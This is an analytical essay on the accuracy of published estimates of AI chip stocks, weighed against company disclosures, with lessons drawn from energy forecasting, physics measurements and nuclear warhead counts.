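Epoch AI has published an accuracy check of the model it uses to estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. One of the check's two comparisons with a true value is for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was less than 1 percent too low.

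Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could be much larger. Epoch AI says actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It reports that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, 90 percent are within a factor of 1.54. Its chip sales methodology gives a factor of 1.5 for 80 percent of data center estimates in general, which corresponds to 1.68 for 90 percent under the same assumption.

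Power estimates are uncertain even for well-documented sites. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147, which would be 23 percent too low if 190 was right.

These checks cover only cooling and power, so they don't test the later steps of a chip count, such as identifying the chips or scaling up from a few sites to a company's total. The Trainium2 error was far larger than any error in the published checks of the cooling model, though Epoch AI reports it in its methodology.

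### Did the errors run the same way?

Twelve pairs have a usable log error; the range for xAI and Tesla is too wide to give one. Seven estimates were too high and five too low. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur 77 percent of the time. The mean log error is +0.09, or about 9 percent too high. These figures use the smallest possible error for the MTIA chips, the largest for Colossus 1 and the middle of the range for Cambricon.

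For most of the estimates, whether the error was too high or too low also means little, because slightly different rounding would reverse it. Only five errors are too large for that, and they split as evenly as five can. The forecast of Blackwell sales and the estimates for Trainium2 and MTIA were too high, while Epoch AI's Blackwell count and Omdia's count for the four cloud companies were too low.

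| Group | Pairs | Too high / too low | Mean log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-based | 2 | 1 / 1 | −0.05 |
| Customer-based | 3 | 2 / 1 | +0.06 |
| Site or power | 4 | 2 / 2 | +0.15 |
| Forecasts | 2 | 1 / 1 | +0.17 |
| Nvidia chips | 8 | 4 / 4 | +0.01 |
| Amazon's and Meta's own chips | 3 | 2 / 1 | +0.32 |
| Chinese chips | 1 | 1 / 0 | +0.02 |

No estimation method stands out. The mean for site-based estimates comes almost entirely from Trainium2, and without it the mean would be +0.01. The type of chip seems to matter more than the method. Estimates of Nvidia's chips were right on average, while estimates of chips that Amazon and Meta design for themselves were about 38 percent too high.

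Such a difference is plausible because Amazon and Meta use most of their own chips internally or rent them out, so outsiders have no sales figures or prices for them.

Three of the five independent errors are for custom chips, and their mean is +0.32. There are ten ways to choose three errors from the five, and two of them give a mean at least that high. If the type of chip made no difference, a mean this high would therefore arise by chance 20 percent of the time.

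### Omdia's two ambiguous readings

The individual cases suggested a more specific pattern, with customer-based counts of Nvidia chips too low and counts of custom chips too high. The Nvidia half depends on whether Omdia counted all of 2024 or only the first nine months, and on whether Meta's 350,000 is the number of H100s it would own or, with slightly different figures, the number it would buy that year. Nobody has settled either question.

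| Reading | Error for four cloud companies | Error for Meta | Mean of the two | Mean of all twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year, Meta would own | −0.29 | +0.07 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Full year, Meta would buy | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Nine months, Meta would own | +0.01 | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Nine months, Meta would buy | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.12 |

Omdia's Nvidia counts were both too low under only one of the four readings, and that reading requires the less likely interpretation of Meta's plan. Even then, the pattern would correctly predict the direction of only four of the five errors (the two Nvidia counts, Trainium2, MTIA and Morgan Stanley's forecast). At least four would fit by chance 19 percent of the time. The real probability of a chance fit is higher, because the pattern came from looking at these same errors.

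The overall mean stays between +0.05 and +0.15 under all four readings. The most uneven split is eight estimates too high and four too low, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 39 percent of the time.

Omdia's count of Meta's own chips was at least twice as high, relative to the truth, as its count of the cloud companies' Hoppers, whether its figures cover nine months or the full year. If Omdia counted only nine months, all its full-year figures, including its 1.5 million MTIA chips, need to rise by about a third. That would move the error for the cloud companies from −0.29 to about zero and the error for MTIA from at least +0.41 to at least +0.70. The higher count for Meta suggests that Omdia estimates the two kinds of chip differently or used a broader definition of Meta's chips. This is only one comparison, though, and Omdia's estimate for Google's TPUs was lower than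 Epoch AI's.

### Thirteen rows from five sources

The estimates in the thirteen pairs come from about five sources. Epoch AI made six of them and Omdia made four. The other three come from Morgan Stanley, the public forecast of November 2024, and the group of analysts that includes IDC.

Epoch AI's Hopper and Blackwell counts divide up the same Nvidia revenue, so overestimating one tends to mean underestimating the other. The opposite signs of their errors are therefore only weak evidence against a shared bias. An assumed price that was too high for both generations would make both counts too low.

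The CoreWeave and Colossus estimates share many assumptions about how much power a server needs. Epoch AI's ownership and data center estimates also use each other as inputs, though the researchers say they use only the independent parts of the ownership data to avoid circular reasoning.

Some pairs of estimates come from different estimators but are checked against the same company figure. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is used to check both You and colleagues' estimate and Morgan Stanley's. If the true number were 1.5 million, You and colleagues' error would fall to +0.51 and Morgan Stanley's would go from −0.02 to −0.09. Similarly, Huang's total of 3 million Blackwells affects the measured errors of both the Epoch AI estimate and the public forecast.

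A fairer calculation averages each source's independent errors before averaging across sources. Omdia's two errors average +0.06, and the other values are +0.58 for Trainium2, +0.36 for the Blackwell forecast and −0.02 for Morgan Stanley. The mean of the four is +0.24, with a 95 percent interval from −0.20 to +0.68. The typical estimate could therefore be anywhere from 18 percent too low to almost twice the true number.

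That is too vague to show whether outside estimates tend to be too high. If the errors keep varying as much as the five independent ones did, a researcher would need about 25 independent checks to have a good chance of detecting an average error of 20 percent. Collecting that many would take many years at the current rate.

### What companies choose to reveal

More checks of this kind might still mislead, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose an estimator has no bias and a typical log error of 0.35, about the scatter of the five independent errors. If companies published a count only when it was higher than the estimate, every visible error would be negative, and the average would be −0.28. Omdia's error for the four cloud companies was −0.29, so selection alone could produce a shortfall of about that size. If companies were twice as likely to publish when the estimate was too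 low as when it was too high, the average would be −0.09.

The independent errors actually lean high. If companies have mostly published counts that beat expectations, the estimates they *haven't* answered may lean even higher.

AMD and Intel offer some evidence that companies disclose less about AI chip sales when those sales disappoint. AMD told investors when quarterly sales of its MI300 chips first passed $1 billion and that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. In early 2025, export controls and weak demand for a new chip hurt sales, and AMD didn't say how much of its data center revenue came from AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their share fell from about half in late 2024 to about 30 percent by the second quarter of 2025, though its range for AI chip revenue that quarter is $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Intel missed its $500 million sales target for Gaudi chips in 2024,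 set a much higher target for 2025, and then apparently stopped reporting Gaudi revenue. An analyst who took silence as a sign of steady growth would have overestimated both companies' AI chip sales.

But companies sometimes hold back flattering numbers. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, SpaceX stated in an earlier draft of its prospectus that the first two clusters at Colossus 2 had cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure before filing. It may have wanted to keep the number from competitors, or may have doubted the calculation.

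Large round forecasts attract attention even when the chips don't exist yet. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was nearing a total of 1.44 million GPUs, but the company had yet to add 46 percent of them. Similarly, Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia had sold 3.6 million Blackwells to the top four cloud companies, when those companies had only ordered them.

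Other companies describe their computing in dollars. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year and had about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs. Without prices and a breakdown by chip, neither figure can be used to test an estimate of how many chips Anthropic uses.

Companies that don't publish chip totals may also differ from those that do. Google and Huawei have given no totals for their AI chips, and little is known about Microsoft's Maia chips. Epoch AI thinks the chip families it leaves out, including Maia and MTIA, probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Part of its reasoning is that if another company had reached the scale of AMD or Trainium, "we would be hearing more about it". This reasoning makes more sense for a startup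 looking for customers than for a company that uses its chips internally.

Nvidia's two totals and Amazon's Trainium2 count together cover about 12.5 million H100-equivalents, over 60 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The independent checks cover about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of the stock. They consist of the 1.3 million Hoppers that the four cloud companies bought and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s, and exclude forecasts and Meta's low-powered MTIA chips.

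## Correcting the next estimate

When a company discloses a count that differs from an estimate, the estimator can correct that estimate by replacing it with the company's figure. For later estimates, when the count isn't known yet, the estimator can shift the number by the average past error or widen the interval around it.

### Replacing the estimate

It makes sense to replace an estimate with the company's figure when that figure is more precise and covers the same chips, stage and dates. Amazon's Trainium2 count was good enough for Epoch AI to adopt. The new figure still needs a range because "over 1.4 million" and "landed" leave some doubt.

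A heavily rounded figure should narrow an estimate instead of replacing it. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, Nvidia had sold 3.5 to 4.5 million Hoppers. Epoch AI's interval was about 3.9 to 4.8 million if errors in rows with the same price range move together. The two ranges overlap from 3.9 to 4.5 million. But Epoch AI had already set its prices with Huang's figure in mind, so using the overlap counts some evidence twice.

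An estimator who corrects a number but keeps the method behind it can repeat the error. For example, they could adopt Amazon's count for Trainium2, then make the same mistake by estimating Trainium3 from the planned size of two data centers.

### Shifting later estimates

An analyst shifts an estimate by dividing it by the ratio that the average past log error implies, such as 1.22 for an average of +0.20. This helps if whatever caused the past errors will also affect the next estimate.

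In the earlier example, an analyst makes six quarterly estimates for one chip. The estimates share a price error, and each also has its own quarterly error. Both kinds of error have a typical size of 0.10 on the log scale. The analyst has no overall bias. The seller then discloses all six counts, and the analyst shifts the next estimate by the average error.

| Next estimate | Typical log error without the shift | With the shift |
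|---|---|---|
| Same chip, same assumed price | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| New chip, new assumed price | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Shifting the next estimate by the error in the last one removes most of the price error if the next estimate covers another quarter of the same chip. A new chip's price error is unrelated to the old chip's, so the shift adds the old error to the new estimate and increases the typical error by about 25%.

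The analyst could easily mistake the old price error for a lasting bias. The six errors would scatter around their average by only about 0.10, so the average would appear accurate to within about 0.04. A price error of ordinary size would be two and a half times that margin and would therefore look too large to be chance.

A limited shift might help with Epoch AI's Blackwell count. If the count was 15 percent too low because the assumed price was too high, it would be reasonable to raise the next Blackwell count by 18 percent or, better, to lower the assumed price. That error wouldn't justify raising the count for Rubin, which will have its own price. And if Huang's total was higher because it included chips that Nvidia hadn't yet booked as revenue, lowering the assumed price would be a mistake even for Blackwell.

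A general correction for all chip estimates is harder to defend. The independent errors, averaged by source, came to +0.24 in log terms, an overestimate by a factor of 1.27. The typical error in that average is about 0.14. Correcting by the average removes the true bias but adds the average's own error, so it helps only if the true bias is larger than about 0.14. The measured bias is larger, which slightly favors a correction. But dividing every estimate by 1.27 would have made Epoch AI's Blackwell count 33 percent too low instead of 15, and Omdia's count for the four cloud companies 41 percent too low instead of 25.

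### What happened to past bias in energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration has published long-range energy projections for decades, so researchers can test whether correcting for past bias works. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, measured the projections' errors up to 2002 and used them to correct projections published from 2003 to 2014. The correction made the projections worse for most of the 18 quantities they studied, with the exceptions of coal production and household energy use.

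Leaving the projection unchanged and centering a bell curve on it, with a spread based on past errors, worked better. This was the best or second-best method for 14 of the 18 quantities. Only 14 percent of outcomes fell between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios, though the EIA had never said how likely outcomes were to fall in that range.

Some biases persist from one estimate to the next. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) found that projections for 20 of 31 measures had been too high more often than too low. Projections of electricity from coal were too high 98 percent of the time, and projections of solar power were too low about 80 percent of the time. One known reason for the solar error is that the EIA's main projection assumes that laws stay the same and tax credits expire on schedule. Congress kept extending the credits for wind and solar power.

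Even then, changing the assumption behind an estimate is safer than adjusting the estimate itself. A user who raised every solar projection by the average past error would overshoot if Congress stopped renewing a credit. The EIA also warns that its biases may change as it updates its model. Epoch AI changes its model too, as it did for Google's TPUs, so a correction based on an old version's errors could be out of date within weeks.

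### Widening the interval

Widening is the better response when past errors were larger than the intervals allowed but nobody knows which way the next one will go.

Suppose an analyst estimates 1 million chips and gives a 90 percent interval of a factor of 1.3 either way, or 770,000 to 1.3 million. On a bell curve, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the interval implies a standard deviation of

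*ln(1.3) ÷ 1.645 = 0.16*

The analyst then squares five past log errors, averages the squares and takes the square root. This root mean square comes to 0.39, more than twice what the interval implies. An interval that matched the past errors would reach a factor of

*e^(1.645 × 0.39) = 1.9*

either way, or from 530,000 to 1.9 million chips.

The five independent errors in the chip record have a root mean square of 0.38, so the example is close to the real case. A root mean square calculated from only five errors is uncertain. The usual small-sample correction replaces 1.645 with 2.015, which raises the factor from 1.9 to about 2.2.

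The root mean square includes any average bias as well as the scatter around it. A wider interval therefore allows for a bias without assuming it will continue in the same direction.

If the past errors are a fair guide, the original interval would contain the true count only half the time. Its expected interval score, where lower is better, would be 2.9, compared with 1.6 for the wider interval. If the original interval was right, its expected score would be 0.7, compared with 1.3 for the wider one. Failing to widen the interval when it's needed therefore worsens the expected score about twice as much as widening it when it isn't.

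Applying the same factor to every estimate would discard what estimators know about which of their figures are less reliable, such as Epoch AI's doubts about its Trainium count. To keep that information, a researcher can divide each error by the standard deviation its interval implied, then widen all the intervals in proportion to their original widths. If Epoch AI's ranges are treated as 90 percent intervals, and the widest reading is used for Nvidia, the errors were 0.7 standard deviations for Hopper, 1.7 for Blackwell and 4.5 for Trainium2.

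Based on all three, a factor of 1.3 should become 2.1, but without Trainium2 it should become only 1.4. The correction depends heavily on one bad estimate, which is a good reason to look at fields with longer records.

### Overconfidence in physics and population projections

Physicists publish error ranges and later measure the same quantities more precisely, so others can check the old ranges. Henrion and Fischhoff checked such ranges in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent fell outside their 98 percent intervals, when only 2 percent should have. In seven other groups of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

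Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 old measurements from nuclear and particle physics with much more precise new ones. Depending on the type of measurement, 15 to 30 percent of the old values were more than two standard deviations from the new ones, compared with the 5 percent expected from a bell curve. About 5 percent were more than four standard deviations off, some 700 times as many as expected. These figures exclude the largest errors, those of ten standard deviations or more.

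Repeated measurements of uranium in soil near a former weapons plant in Ohio showed a similar pattern. Shlyakhter analyzed United Nations population projections for 114 countries and the EIA's energy projections for 1990, treating the gap between the low and high projections as a 68 percent interval. Large misses were much more common in these projections than in physics.

Shlyakhter modeled these errors by assuming that experts understate their standard deviations by a random amount, which makes large errors more common than on a bell curve. For physical measurements, the resulting 90 percent interval extends about 3 stated standard deviations on either side of the estimate, instead of the bell curve's 1.645. For population and energy projections, it extends about 6.

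| Basis for the interval | Factor either way | Interval around 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own interval | 1.3 | 770,000–1.3 million |
| Shlyakhter's curve for physical measurements | 1.6 | 620,000–1.6 million |
| Past log errors of 0.39 | 1.9 | 530,000–1.9 million |
| The same, allowing for only five errors | 2.2 | 460,000–2.2 million |
| Shlyakhter's curve for population and energy | 2.7 | 370,000–2.7 million |

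Physics also shows that agreement between estimates can mislead. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below the modern one. An estimator who took that agreement as a sign of accuracy would have narrowed the range when it needed to be wider.

### Adding up a country's chips

An inspector checking a country's declaration cares about its total computing power, not about one chip. Adding up several chip types reduces the percentage error only if their errors are unrelated. For *n* types that contribute equally to the total, the typical log error of the total is approximately

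*√(shared error² + separate error² ÷ n)*

Some errors affect the estimates for every type of chip. For example, if Epoch AI's customs data led it to assign a country too large a share of the world's chips, it could overestimate the number of each imported type there. An estimate of chips in use would also be too high for every type if chips take longer to install than the estimator assumed.

Suppose a country has five types of chip. Each estimate has a separate error of typical size 0.20 and a shared error of 0.15, which combine to 0.25. A 90 percent interval for one type would reach a factor of 1.5 either way. For the country's total, the typical error would be 0.175 and the factor 1.33. Treating all the errors as unrelated would give a factor of only 1.20. Even with a hundred types, the factor couldn't fall below 1.28, because the shared error would still be 0.15. *Not Normal* (2016) makes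 the same point about scientific measurements, in which more data can't make some systematic errors arbitrarily small.

The narrower interval would lead to more false accusations. If the inspector objected whenever the estimate was more than 20 percent above the declaration, about 15 percent of honest governments would face an objection. With the correct factor of 1.33, 5 percent would.

Errors in dividing up a known total offset each other, because overestimating one part means underestimating another. The EIA's projections were off by an average of 49 percent for electricity from coal and 46 percent for solar power, but by only 7 percent for total electricity sales. Epoch AI's errors also offset each other when it divided Nvidia's revenue between Hopper and Blackwell. A national total can therefore be more accurate than its parts if the main error is in the mix of chips, but not if it is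 in the number of chips that reached the country.

### The American warhead count

Outside estimates can also be very accurate. The Federation of American Scientists has long estimated the size of the US nuclear stockpile, which was secret until 2010. That May, an official fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), gave the number as 5,113 warheads on September 30, 2009. According to Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the federation's February 2009 estimate was off by 87 warheads. The error was less than 2 percent, even though the estimate was made seven months before the date of the count.

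The next disclosure came four years later. Kristensen reported in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the stockpile had 4,804 warheads in September 2013, while the federation's latest estimate was 4,650. The estimate was too low by 154 warheads, or 3 percent.

That second estimate wasn't fully independent. An official, Donald Cook, had said that the stockpile was 87 percent below its Cold War peak, which would mean 4,063 warheads. That didn't fit the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, so Kristensen asked Cook to check the figure. Cook corrected it to "approximately 85%", or about 4,688 warheads, according to the federation's *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*. If Cook rounded to the nearest percent, the true number was between about 4,530 and 4,840, so the estimators had an official range that contained the number they were trying to estimate.

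Warheads were also easier to estimate than chips. The stockpile shrank by only 6 percent between the two disclosures, while the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a single year. Officials had also announced some of the cuts in advance as proportions, including one of nearly half from the 2001 level, and AI chip estimators rarely get information that useful.

### Whether these fields are enough like chips

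Someone who estimates chip shipments could object that none of these records applies. The EIA projects many years ahead, while most chip estimates cover past sales. Physical constants, unlike chips, have no price or release date. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* points out that basing intervals on past errors assumes future errors will follow the same distribution. That is doubtful even within one field. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that both the energy system and the way people forecast it can change.

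Shlyakhter accepts that a standard widening factor ignores the details of a particular study, and recommends using the record that most closely resembles the case. The analyst should first work out an interval in the usual way, then apply the factor as a separate, clearly stated step, so that anyone who disagrees with the factor can undo it.

The physics factor of 1.6 looks too small for chips, though five errors are too few to be sure. An estimate of past sales seems closer to a measurement, which would suggest using 1.6, and a forecast of next year's production seems closer to an energy projection, which would suggest 2.7. But in the chip record, the three independent estimates of past purchases and deployments had larger errors than the two forecasts, with a root mean square of 0.44 compared with 0.25.

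The other fields show that stated ranges are often too narrow, but they are less useful for deciding exactly how much to widen them. Particle physicists, soil analysts, demographers and energy forecasters use very different methods, and all of them underestimated how often they would be far off. The warhead estimates show that a field can do better when officials provide regular clues. For chips, a factor of about 2 is a reasonable starting point when the estimator has no close disclosure. A narrower range is justified when a company has recently published a chip count or its power capacity, as CoreWeave has.

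### Preparing for the next disclosure

Estimators could make the next check much easier by archiving every release. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) omits the tables of percentage errors that earlier editions included, but its data file has projections going back to 2005, so anyone can calculate the errors. A chip archive should include the simulation results as well as the estimates and ranges. Readers could have used those results to tell which of the three possible intervals for Nvidia's Blackwell total followed from Epoch AI's model.

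Estimators should also keep some disclosures out of the model. Kaack and colleagues tested every method on years they hadn't used to fit it. Epoch AI could have used Huang's Hopper total to set prices and kept the Blackwell total only for testing. But researchers can't forget a number they have read, and they may stop looking for mistakes once their model agrees with it. They could give the inputs to a colleague who hasn't seen the total. They could also publish one estimate that uses the disclosure and one that doesn't, and score only the second.

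The surest method is to publish a dated prediction before each earnings date, stating the chip, unit, stage, period and 90 percent interval. Cambricon's next annual report and any update to Nvidia's GPU count are obvious opportunities to do this.

Most earnings reports won't include a chip count, but they do include numbers that go into the estimates, such as Nvidia's computing revenue, Broadcom's AI revenue and CoreWeave's active power. Predicting those every quarter would provide many more checks, although it wouldn't test the assumed prices. The estimator should also list in advance which companies might disclose a count, then record which ones don't, so that the results don't reflect only the numbers that companies wanted people to see.

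Companies or governments could remove that problem by publishing counts on fixed dates. But voluntary disclosure can lapse even after a government has praised its benefits. After the Pentagon stopped releasing the size of the nuclear stockpile, the Federation of American Scientists had to ask the Energy Department to declassify the figure, under a rule that lets the public propose declassification.

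Each company or treaty party could report twice a year, on the same two dates, how many packages of each chip model it had received and how many were running. It should report chips in China separately and give exact numbers instead of "over" or "hundreds of thousands". Six companies reporting twice a year would provide 12 checks a year. Researchers need about 25 checks to detect an average error of 20 percent. Collecting them would take a little over two years if the errors were unrelated, and longer if the estimates used the same prices.
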